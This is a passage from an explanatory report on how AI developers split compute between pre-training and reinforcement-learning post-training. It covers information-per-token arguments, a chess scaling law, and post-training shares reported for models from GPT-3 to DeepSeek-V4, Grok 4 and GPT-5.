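rollout of 10,000 tokens: at most 1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0001 bits per token

rollout of 1,000,000 tokens: at most 0.000001 bits per token

By this count, pre-training provides 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning with the shorter rollouts, and 3 million times as much as with the longer ones. Ord summarizes the difference more cautiously, as 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. The gap widens as developers train models on longer tasks.

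Even 1 bit is optimistic. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result carries this much information on average:

bits = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward carries 1 bit of information only when the success rate is 50%. At a success rate of 2% or 98%, it carries 0.14 bits. The essay *bits per sample* argues that rewards carry this little information for most of training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that generating a token is much more expensive than reading one, so RL's disadvantage per dollar is even larger.

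Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is much more useful than the rest. For example, knowing whether a proof worked is much more useful than predicting the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more information than a yes or no.

In Khatri and colleagues' runs, the pass rate rose quickly over the first 1,000 steps, even though those steps supplied at most 768,000 bits of reward, or 96 kilobytes. Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens supplies about 5.6 terabytes, almost 60 million times as much. If a bit of reward were only as useful as a bit of pre-training data, the improvement would have been too small to notice.

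Those few bits can also give a model information that no text contains. A web page can describe how people solve a problem, but the model has to try its own attempts to learn which of them work. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, an earlier experiment in which a small model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model after 16,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning can take a system past human ability, as it did with DeepMind's Go programs.

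He thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills very well. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects the developer never had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills the model practises. If so, benchmark gains in mathematics and programming would predict less about a model's other abilities than they used to. Khatri and colleagues saw gains in both subjects when they trained on mathematics and code together, but that doesn't test his claim, which is about subjects left out of training.

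### Gains from training and gains from longer answers

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at answers of a given length and teaches it to make use of much longer ones. Ord tried to separate these effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He used the newer model's scores at various lengths to estimate how it would score with answers as short as the older model's. He attributed any improvement over the older model at that length to training, and the rest to longer answers, which had up to 30 times as many tokens.

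| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Longer answers raise the cost of every use, so Ord considers them the more important and more expensive effect of reinforcement learning.

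The shares in the last column can't divide the credit between training and longer answers, because most of the gain needed both. The older model couldn't have gained 45 points just by writing more, since it had not learned to use the extra tokens well. Ord also compared only one pair of models, and Anthropic has not said how it made the newer one. An earlier Epoch AI analysis turned off the newer model's extended reasoning and attributed about half of the improvement to training, but the newer model's answers were still about twice as long as the older model's.

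Reinforcement learning also made answers longer in more recent training runs. In Chen and colleagues' run with GLM-5, the model's tool calls per attempt rose from 20 to 51, and its responses between calls roughly tripled in length. The longer attempts made the run more expensive, but the average reward stayed flat because most of the tasks were too easy.

### Reaching the same score with fewer tokens

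The strongest reply to Ord's argument about longer answers is that the number of tokens needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score.

That is almost nine times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year across tasks. Some of that decline comes from cheaper chips and faster software. The estimate also relies on benchmarks, which tend to make small models trained to imitate larger ones look better than they are.

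Developers can also train directly for shorter answers through distillation, the method DeepSeek used to merge its expert models into one. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version in which a teacher model scores every token the student model writes, which gives far more feedback than one bit per rollout. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that, by the company's own figures, a student reached 70% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 chip-hours of this training, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning.

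Two experiments from 2026 used the method to shorten reasoning. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as teacher and student. The teacher was told to be concise, and the student was trained to match it without that instruction. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open software for language models, transferred a teacher's shorter reasoning to a 35-billion-parameter student without lowering the student's performance. That experiment used one eight-chip server and no rewards for correct answers.

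These savings apply to abilities that some model already has. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the newest and hardest tasks still need long answers, partly because they take more steps to complete. At the fastest rate of price decline Epoch AI considers, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $5,000 a year later, but by then users may have moved on to harder tasks.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation works only if the teacher has abilities the student did not pick up in its own training and the two models reason in compatible ways. A higher test score alone is not enough. A developer can therefore copy a new skill cheaply, but someone must first pay for the long rollouts that produce it.

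## How a fixed budget is best divided between pre-training and post-training

A developer with a fixed budget should divide it so that the last dollar spent on pre-training improves the model as much as the last dollar spent on post-training. If a dollar would improve the model more in the other stage, moving it there produces a better model for the same total spending.

How much good a dollar does depends on how much the developer already spends on that stage. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pre-training adds 10 points to a test score, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 5:

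score = constant + 10 × log₁₀(pre-training dollars) + 5 × log₁₀(RL dollars)

The gain from one more dollar is then proportional to 10 ÷ (pre-training dollars) in one stage and 5 ÷ (RL dollars) in the other. The two are equal when reinforcement learning gets half as much as pre-training, or a third of the total. With $100 million to spend, the formula gives:

| Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Score compared with the first row |
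|---|---|---|
| $99 million | $1 million | 0 |
| $90 million | $10 million | +4.6 |
| $67 million | $33 million | +5.9 |
| $50 million | $50 million | +5.5 |
| $20 million | $80 million | +2.6 |

In the first row, moving a dollar from pre-training to reinforcement learning adds about 50 times as much to the score as it subtracts, although reinforcement learning is the weaker stage in this example. A new stage looks attractive because developers have spent so little on it, and most of this advantage is gone after the first $9 million. The score hardly changes near the best split, so a developer that divides the money evenly loses only 0.4 points.

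The rule applies to dollars, and a FLOP of reinforcement learning usually costs more than a FLOP of pre-training. In this formula, a higher price lowers the score but leaves the best division of dollars unchanged, because multiplying a price by a constant shifts the logarithm by the same amount however the dollars are divided. The division of FLOP does change: if reinforcement learning costs four times as much per FLOP and gets a third of the money, it gets only 11% of the FLOP.

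### Early gains from post-training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to compare the two kinds of spending. They took a model trained with compute C, improved it after pre-training, and estimated the compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to match it. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain:

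compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The survey relied on published results, so it often gave only a lower bound on the gain from an improvement. For example, the 6.7-billion-parameter Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times the compute, so Toolformer's gain was equivalent to using more than 20 times the compute. The survey also covered improvements that involve no training, such as better prompts.

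| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of pre-training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
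| InstructGPT | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the improvements had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of pre-training. For a model that cost $10 million to pre-train, a gain of 5 at 1% of the cost means paying $100,000 for an improvement that would otherwise have required another $40 million of pre-training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applied the same measure to early reasoning models and found a gain of roughly 10 on three tests of science and mathematics.

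These multiples apply only to the tasks that an improvement helps with, whereas more pre-training helps with nearly all tasks. They also describe the first spending on a new method, when gains are cheapest. A developer deciding whether to double its reinforcement learning budget needs to know how much the additional spending would improve the model, which a compute-equivalent gain does not measure.

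### Why reinforcement learning needs a capable base model

The gains from pre-training and post-training are complementary, although the formula at the start of this section treats them as independent. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a good answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Better pre-training makes good answers more common, which makes reinforcement learning cheaper.

Three hypothetical base models attempt the same kind of task. Each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, and generating a million tokens costs $2. Each training step has 768 rollouts in groups of 16, as in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

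| Success rate | Groups with at least one success | Average successes per step | Tokens per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 77 | 100,000 | $0.20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.8 | 10 million | $20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% | 0.008 | 1 billion | $2,000 |

The first model learns from most groups. The second gets less than one success per step, and the third gets one about every 130 steps. Each success for the third model costs as much as buying one of the more expensive RL tasks, and the model needs many successes to learn reliably.

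A modest improvement in the base model can move a task up this table. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, its success rate is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power. An accuracy of 32% per step gives about 1 success in 100,000 attempts, 50% gives 1 in 1,000, and 79% gives 1 in 10.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) models the same relationship mathematically. In this model, performance with reinforcement learning alone stayed flat for a long time and then rose quickly. Supervised fine-tuning gives feedback on every step, so it started working immediately and shortened the flat period. The team saw the same pattern when it trained the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on school mathematics. The reward stayed near zero early in the run if the language model had not been fine-tuned first.

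Developers can also loosen the criterion for rewarding an attempt. In Patel and colleagues' model, rewarding attempts with at least nine of ten steps correct makes accuracy rise nine times as fast at the start. But this also rewards attempts that contain a mistake, which slows progress later.

Developers originally built larger models partly because post-training needed a more capable base model. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow quotes Dario Amodei as saying that developers scaled models up because earlier ones were not smart enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

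### A joint scaling law from chess

Finding the best split by experiment requires many pre-training runs, each followed by reinforcement learning runs of several different lengths. Nobody has published such a study at frontier scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the experiment on chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

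In pre-training, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. The full data set had 54 billion tokens, with four tokens per move. Fine-tuning then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the last stage, they practised on chess puzzles and received a reward only if every move in the solution was correct.

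The team ran reinforcement learning on 36 combinations of model size and pre-training length, using models of four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. It counted 10 FLOP per parameter for each token of reinforcement learning. Generating the token and training on it takes the usual 8, and the other 2 are used to compare the model with an earlier copy of itself, which keeps the model from changing too much.

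The results fit a formula that combines the two stages:

solve rate = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ 10²⁰)

f(L) = 0.03 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × L)

g(N, D) = a + b × log₁₀ D + c × log₁₀ N

L is the loss after pre-training, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and pre-training tokens. The solve rate is the share of moderately hard puzzles that the model solves on its first attempt.

In this law, pre-training affects the solve rate in two ways. A lower pre-training loss raises the solve rate at a given amount of reinforcement learning (RL). If the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the predicted solve rate at 10²⁰ FLOP rises from 24% to 43%. More pre-training text also increases the gain from additional RL. In the team's refits, ten times as much text added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while model size had a smaller effect.

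Pre-training also seemed to limit the solve rate a model could reach through reinforcement learning. The team trained ten 20-million-parameter models long enough to estimate their maximum solve rates on a broader set of puzzles. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and pre-training loss explained most of the difference.

Shen and colleagues used the law to score hundreds of ways to divide each budget. The best share of FLOP for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was best. In the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, more reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak base model. At larger budgets, each further gain from pre-training took more compute, and reinforcement learning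 became the better use of any added FLOP.

The exact percentages matter less than the trend, because many splits gave nearly the same solve rate. The best amount of pre-training text also stayed close to the amount that minimises loss, so planning for reinforcement learning did not require a very different base model.

The best split also depends on how people will use the model. Reinforcement learning consistently helped the models solve puzzles on the first attempt. For the larger models, it only slightly raised the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, and additional pre-training often raised that share more. A developer that can check many answers and keep the best one should therefore spend relatively more on pre-training than one whose users see a single answer.

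This difference bears on a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Shen and colleagues found some of both. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A model still occasionally produces a move with a probability of 1%, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning can teach a model answers it never produces.

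### From chess to frontier models

The largest budget in Shen and colleagues' calculations was 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/500,000 of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Even within the chess experiments, predictions became less accurate for larger models. When the team left out the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from the smaller models, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the other sizes.

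Returns to pre-training also differ between chess and language. Under the team's fitted constants, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable loss by about 44% in chess, compared with 34% for language under the corrected Chinchilla formula. The best split depends on how quickly returns diminish in each stage, so there is no reason to expect 28% to be right for a language model.

The law also assumes that every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds the same amount, but Khatri and colleagues' longer runs levelled off. If that happens with a fixed set of tasks, the best share for reinforcement learning should eventually stop rising. In Patel and colleagues' mathematical model, pre-training always took the largest share, while the share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget and then fell. The model covers only single-layer networks and leaves out the cost of human-written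 training data, so it shows that such a reversal is possible but not at what budget it would occur.

A FLOP of reinforcement learning can also cost more than a FLOP of pre-training, because it can use the hardware less efficiently. Reinforcement learning on the 50-million-parameter chess model took about 160 H200-hours for 2,000 steps, and utilisation would have been only about 1% even if every attempt had reached the length limit. The law assumes that returns depend on the logarithm of RL compute. A higher price per FLOP should therefore leave reinforcement learning's best share of the money roughly unchanged and lower its share of the FLOP, as in the example at the start of this section.

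This relationship has some support outside chess. Shen and colleagues pre-trained a one-billion-parameter language model mostly on mathematical text and saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Versions with more pre-training again improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it. They used only one model size, so they could not test how the best split changes with the budget.

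In chess, pre-training and reinforcement learning also teach the same skill. Frontier labs use reinforcement learning partly to teach skills that web text rarely demonstrates, such as operating software for hours, and more pre-training may be a poor substitute for practicing those skills. This could justify a larger share for reinforcement learning than a chess experiment would suggest. A shortage of good text could also justify a larger share, because it would lower the return on further pre-training.

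The experiments therefore provide fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning is a poor investment when the base model is weak and becomes a better one as pre-training improves. They don't establish what percentage of a frontier model's budget should go to reinforcement learning.

### Dividing the reinforcement learning budget

Once a developer has set aside money for reinforcement learning, it has to choose a model size and divide the compute among generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the model. Wilhelm and Kao studied these choices using versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

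A larger model uses up the budget faster, so it gets fewer training updates. In one set-up, 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP was enough for 100 updates of the 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 21 of the largest. A larger, stronger model may still be the better choice, as it was in Khatri and colleagues' comparison.

The best shares for updates that Wilhelm and Kao reported, about 72% with simple scoring rules and 44% with a separate grading model, are weaker evidence than they appear. The team trained small add-on sets of parameters and assumed that this costs about 85% as much as a full update. At the usual 2 FLOP per parameter for generation and 6 for training, the share for updates is:

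6 × 0.85 ÷ (2 + 6 × 0.85) ≈ 72%

If a 7-billion-parameter grader also reads every token generated by a 3-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives 43%. The reported shares therefore seem to depend mostly on how the team counted compute. In the tests across model sizes, a flat line predicted the reward better than any curve based on the share of compute used for updates.

Scores on other mathematics tests are also inconclusive. The best results for the five scoring methods ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, a gap smaller than the error of about two points expected from chance alone. The study does show that a grading model can use more compute than the model it grades, so developers should include the grading model's compute when they compare budgets.

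There is better evidence on how to divide the rollouts themselves. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours of H200 time to train three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. They divided the total number of rollouts into three factors:

total rollouts = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

With a small budget, making few attempts at each problem worked best, which left enough rollouts for many updates. The best number of attempts rose with the budget, up to a point. On problems that the base model solved 30–60% of the time, with 32 problems per update, the best number stopped rising at about 512 attempts per problem, and going as high as 2,048 brought no further improvement. On problems that the base model solved at most 6% of the time, it levelled off earlier.

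On the easier problems, extra attempts made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do, while on the hard ones they helped it find rare successes. For a task with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 512 attempts has a 40% chance of containing a success, compared with 1.6% for a group of 16, but the larger group uses 32 times as many attempts. The number of problems per update mattered much less.

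### What the formulas leave out

These calculations treat each model as a separate project, but developers often build several releases on one base model. The Allen Institute did this when it extended Olmo 3's reinforcement learning to make Olmo 3.1. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), a paper about search models, notes that people who fine-tune an existing model usually don't count the cost of pre-training it.

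Suppose a developer plans four releases on the same base model, each with its own post-training. In the example at the start of this section, an extra dollar of pre-training would now improve all four. The best plan for $100 million would still put $67 million into pre-training, but each release would get only about $8 million of reinforcement learning. The ratio of pre-training to reinforcement learning spending would be about eight to one for a single release, but two to one for the whole project. Once the base model exists, the money spent on it can't be recovered, and the developer only has to decide whether the next dollar should go to more post-training or towards a new base model.

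Post-training also gives results sooner than pre-training. For Olmo 3, post-training initially took days, while the earlier stages took weeks. A developer can stop an RL run that is going badly, change the tasks and restart from the same base model, but a mistake in the pre-training data may mean repeating months of work.

Larger base models reduce this advantage, because every rollout and experiment costs more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI would have run short of time and compute for experiments if it had tried to greatly expand post-training on a base model as large as GPT-4.5's.

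Splitting spending into smaller runs can also reduce risk, even when the expected loss is the same. A $500 million pre-training run with a 10% chance of failing has an expected loss of $50 million, and so do fifty $10 million RL runs with the same chance of failing. But the fifty runs would almost certainly include dozens of successes, while the single large run could leave the developer with no new model. Developers reduce this risk by testing their methods on small models and by saving copies during the run, so that a crash loses hours of work instead of months, but neither precaution helps much if the problem appears only at full scale.

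## How the post-training share changed from GPT-3 to the models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a base model, with no post-training. In July 2025, xAI said it had used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. The published figures for models in between don't show a steady rise, because developers expanded post-training at different rates and reported different measures.

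The table gives post-training as a percentage of pre-training, so 100% means each took half of the total. Disclosed ratios come from the developer, derived ones are calculated from the developer's numbers or charts, and estimated ones come from outside analysts.

| Model | Post-training as a share of pre-training | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | none | | disclosed |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.8% | FLOP | derived |
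| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.2% | chip-hours | derived |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 5.5% | chip-hours | derived |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | about 10% | unclear | derived from a chart |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | about 1% | dollars | estimated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | under 5% | compute | estimated |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 100% | unclear | derived from a chart |
| Olmo 3 32B (November 2025) | 19% | days | derived |
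| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | over 10% | cost | disclosed |
| Alibaba's Qwen models (January 2026) | about 5% | compute | estimated |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | over 100% | compute | disclosed |

The figures for 2025 alone range from about 1% to about 100%. The estimates for Gemini and Qwen are judgements by the analysts Kourabi and Patel. They think Google did more post-training for Gemini 3 but still little compared with its rivals, and that most Chinese labs had only begun to expand reinforcement learning.

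### Post-training at about one percent

In its paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI counted compute in petaflop/s-days. One of these is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 of them. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60:

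(4.9 + 60) ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

Davidson and colleagues' survey lists a lower figure of 0.31% for InstructGPT. By either figure, post-training was small compared with pre-training.

Post-training remained a small share of training compute for years. According to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until around September 2024, when reasoning models such as o1 gave developers a productive way to use more post-training. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that every developer was still spending only a small amount on the reinforcement learning used to train such models (quoted in Signal to Noise's *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*).

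### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek is the only leading developer whose own figures show the change over several models. Post-training accounted for 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3. That 5,000 excludes the chip-hours spent on the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

R1 started from the same base model as V3. That base had seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pre-training, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits this with enabling it to propose plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. DeepSeek later published what the work cost:

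| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental version trained without fine-tuning first | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total is 5.5% of the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek spent pre-training the base model. Without R1-Zero, which DeepSeek used to produce some of R1's early training data, the share would be 1.7%. As with V3, the figures leave out failed experiments and staff.

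By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had concluded that open models did badly on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little compute on post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost. If that cost is for the original pre-training of V3, the post-training budget was at least 266,000 chip-hours, or about $530,000, 1.8 times the total for R1.

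DeepSeek also trained the V3.2 base on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to a form of attention that needs less compute. At V3's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, this would have taken about 170,000 chip-hours. Adding them to the pre-training total would raise the 10% threshold only slightly, to about 283,000 chip-hours.

DeepSeek spent part of its post-training budget on six specialist models for internal use only. It trained each one with large-scale reinforcement learning in a different area, such as mathematics, programming or web search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which performed slightly worse than they did until it went through thousands of steps of its own reinforcement learning. For tool-use tasks, the team generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts.

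DeepSeek also had to keep longer runs stable. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program and train on them with another, and in a mixture-of-experts model the two programs can send the same token to different experts. Training then adjusts parameters that didn't produce the rollout. To prevent this, DeepSeek recorded which experts each token used during generation and used the same ones in training. It also skipped below-average rollouts that the updated model had become much less likely to write, because learning from them could destabilise the run.

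For V4, DeepSeek replaced the final reinforcement learning run with distillation from the specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* describes other changes that probably added compute. The model has three levels of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek trained separate specialists for them, with different length limits. For tasks that a simple program can't check, the model judged its own answers, and reinforcement learning trained both its judgement and its answers.

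This description isn't enough to calculate V4's share. Pre-training V4-Pro took about three times as many FLOP as pre-training V3, so post-training would also have had to triple to stay at 10%. If DeepSeek had spent the same amount on post-training as it did for V3.2, the share would have fallen to between 3% and 4%. The share can therefore fall even when the post-training budget stays constant or grows.

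### Grok 4 and the problem of units

When xAI launched Grok 4, it showed a chart in which the bars for reinforcement learning and pre-training were about the same height. It also said it had used ten times as much reinforcement learning as for the reasoning version of Grok 3, which puts Grok 3's reinforcement learning at about 10% of pre-training. The two launches were less than five months apart.

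It is unclear whether the bars represent FLOP or chip time, and the difference is large. Suppose that pre-training ran at 35% utilisation, as DeepSeek's did, and reinforcement learning at 10%. Equal bars would then have two very different meanings:

| If the bars show | RL's share of total FLOP | RL's share of total chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chip-hours | 22% | 50% |
| Equal FLOP | 50% | 78% |

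Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 are inconclusive. They imply a high average chip speed, which would be unlikely if xAI had spent months on reinforcement learning at low utilisation. Either xAI ran its chips unusually efficiently, or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

The same problem affects the comparison between InstructGPT and R1, because OpenAI counted FLOP and DeepSeek counted chip-hours. The reported share tripled, from 1.8% to 5.5%. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% in reinforcement learning. If V3's pre-training ran at 35% utilisation, R1's post-training would come to only 0.8–3.2% of the pre-training FLOP. InstructGPT's 1.8% falls inside that range, so post-training FLOP may not have increased relative to pre-training.

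Olmo 3's post-training took 19% as long as the earlier stages but used less than 1% as many tokens, so its share depends heavily on the measure. Ettinger and colleagues reported elapsed time because they thought it more representative than a single dollar figure. Elapsed time reflects the repeated runs and the long answers the model had to write in every evaluation, but not the number of chips in use.

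The extra reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 is easier to compare because the number of chips is known. It used 224 chips for 21 days, or about 113,000 chip-hours, which is 11% of the roughly 983,000 that pre-training took. That is close to DeepSeek's figure for V3.2, although DeepSeek's covers all of post-training rather than one additional run.

The soundest comparison in the table is between V3 and R1, because they share a base model and chip type, and DeepSeek counted chip-hours for both. For V3.2, DeepSeek compares a compute budget with a cost, wording that fits chip-hours or dollars better than FLOP, but the figure is a lower bound and less detailed.

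### Cursor's borrowed base model

Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported that it had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold for its programming model, Composer 1.5, without changing the base model, and that post-training had taken more compute than the base model's pre-training. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, calls this the clearest evidence that the balance between the two stages has reversed.

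Kourabi and Patel describe Cursor as a company that post-trains competitive models without a frontier lab's resources. When a company starts from someone else's base model, all the training it pays for is post-training. The ratio then compares one company's spending with another's, so it is weaker evidence of how a single company divides its own budget.

A small base model also makes the ratio easy to reach. If Cursor's base had cost as much to pre-train as DeepSeek-V3, matching it would have taken 2.7 million chip-hours of post-training, or about $5.3 million. That is a large sum for a start-up but only about 1% of what Grok 4 is thought to have cost. Matching the pre-training of a frontier model would cost much more.

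Cursor also has fewer alternatives than a laboratory. When reinforcement learning becomes less and less productive, a laboratory can spend its next dollar on a better base model, but Cursor would have to wait for another company to release one or start its own pre-training programme. So it can make sense for Cursor to continue reinforcement learning well past the point at which a laboratory would stop. Composer is also a programming model, so it can gain a lot from practice in one subject without needing the breadth that more pre-training provides.

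### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new whole-number model in OpenAI's GPT series used roughly 100 times more training compute than the last. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI explains that a 100-fold increase every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. A 100-fold increase every three years might be feasible, but would still require nearly fivefold growth each year. Only one data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was thought large enough for a training run with 100 times the compute of GPT-4.

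OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI thinks it probably began as an attempt at GPT-5. GPT-5 came out six months later, and Epoch AI estimates that its final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. No earlier GPT had used less training compute than its predecessor.

Epoch AI explains the change by comparing the cost of improving a model through each stage. It assumes, for illustration, that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, though it says the true cost was probably a little below Grok 4's $500 million. With the new reasoning methods, tripling spending on post-training was at least as useful as tripling it on pre-training. Under Epoch's assumptions, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for pre-training. If tripling is equally useful in either stage, the best plan is to divide the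 money equally, so a developer spending 1% on post-training is spending far too little on it.

The reasoning methods could also replace some pre-training. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that they allowed a model to reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the saving varies between benchmarks and the estimate rests on limited data. At that rate, a developer who spent $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match a model that had taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training without these methods. Post-training spending would rise from 1% to 10% of pre-training spending while staying the same in dollars.

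More efficient pre-training can also raise the ratio of post-training to pre-training compute. Magic cites results that indicate a 2.5-fold gain in pre-training efficiency over Kimi K2 for its successor, Kimi K3, and a 3.3-fold gain for Meta's Muse Spark. If a developer used such gains only to shrink pre-training, post-training compute equal to 10% of pre-training compute would become 25% or 33% of it. The efficiency gains alone don't establish how either developer divided its compute.

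The low price of post-training explains why OpenAI would want more of it, but OpenAI could have applied it to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gives three reasons why it probably didn't:

- Reinforcement learning on a new model takes many experiments, and each is slower and more expensive when the model is large.
- OpenAI needed more good tasks, which take time to design and collect.
- It was in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

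The first two also explain why OpenAI didn't keep post-training the smaller model until the total matched GPT-4.5's. DeepSeek's trouble with unstable runs somewhat supports the idea that reinforcement learning is hard to expand all at once. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI doubts this was decisive, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

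All of this is inference from outside OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel give a less flattering account, in which OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series while it had problems with pre-training. They say post-training alone drove 18 months of progress at OpenAI, while Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pre-training runs over the same period.

If OpenAI chose a small base model because reinforcement learning offered better returns, other developers should have made similar choices. If it chose one because its larger pre-training runs had gone badly, GPT-5 mainly shows how much a developer can get out of an old base model. The gains that Kourabi and Patel report at other companies favour the second explanation. But both could be true, since trouble with pre-training would have made reinforcement learning the better investment.

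If OpenAI reused GPT-4o as the base for GPT-5, it would have needed no new spending on a base model, much like Cursor. GPT-5's low total would then be weak evidence about its post-training share. Pre-training GPT-4o took an estimated 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $10 million to $50 million at the price implied by the estimates for Grok 4. OpenAI could have spent $100 million on post-training, at least twice the cost of pre-training GPT-4o, and still have spent less in total than on GPT-4.5.

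### The prediction for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI was about to get many more chips. Like Ord, it also thought that cheap increases in post-training would soon run out. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI expected such growth to end within about a year.

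Epoch AI thought the prediction could fail if developers ran short of good text or RL environments, or if "training compute" became too vague a term to test it. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, for example, it's unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. The same question applies to DeepSeek's specialists.

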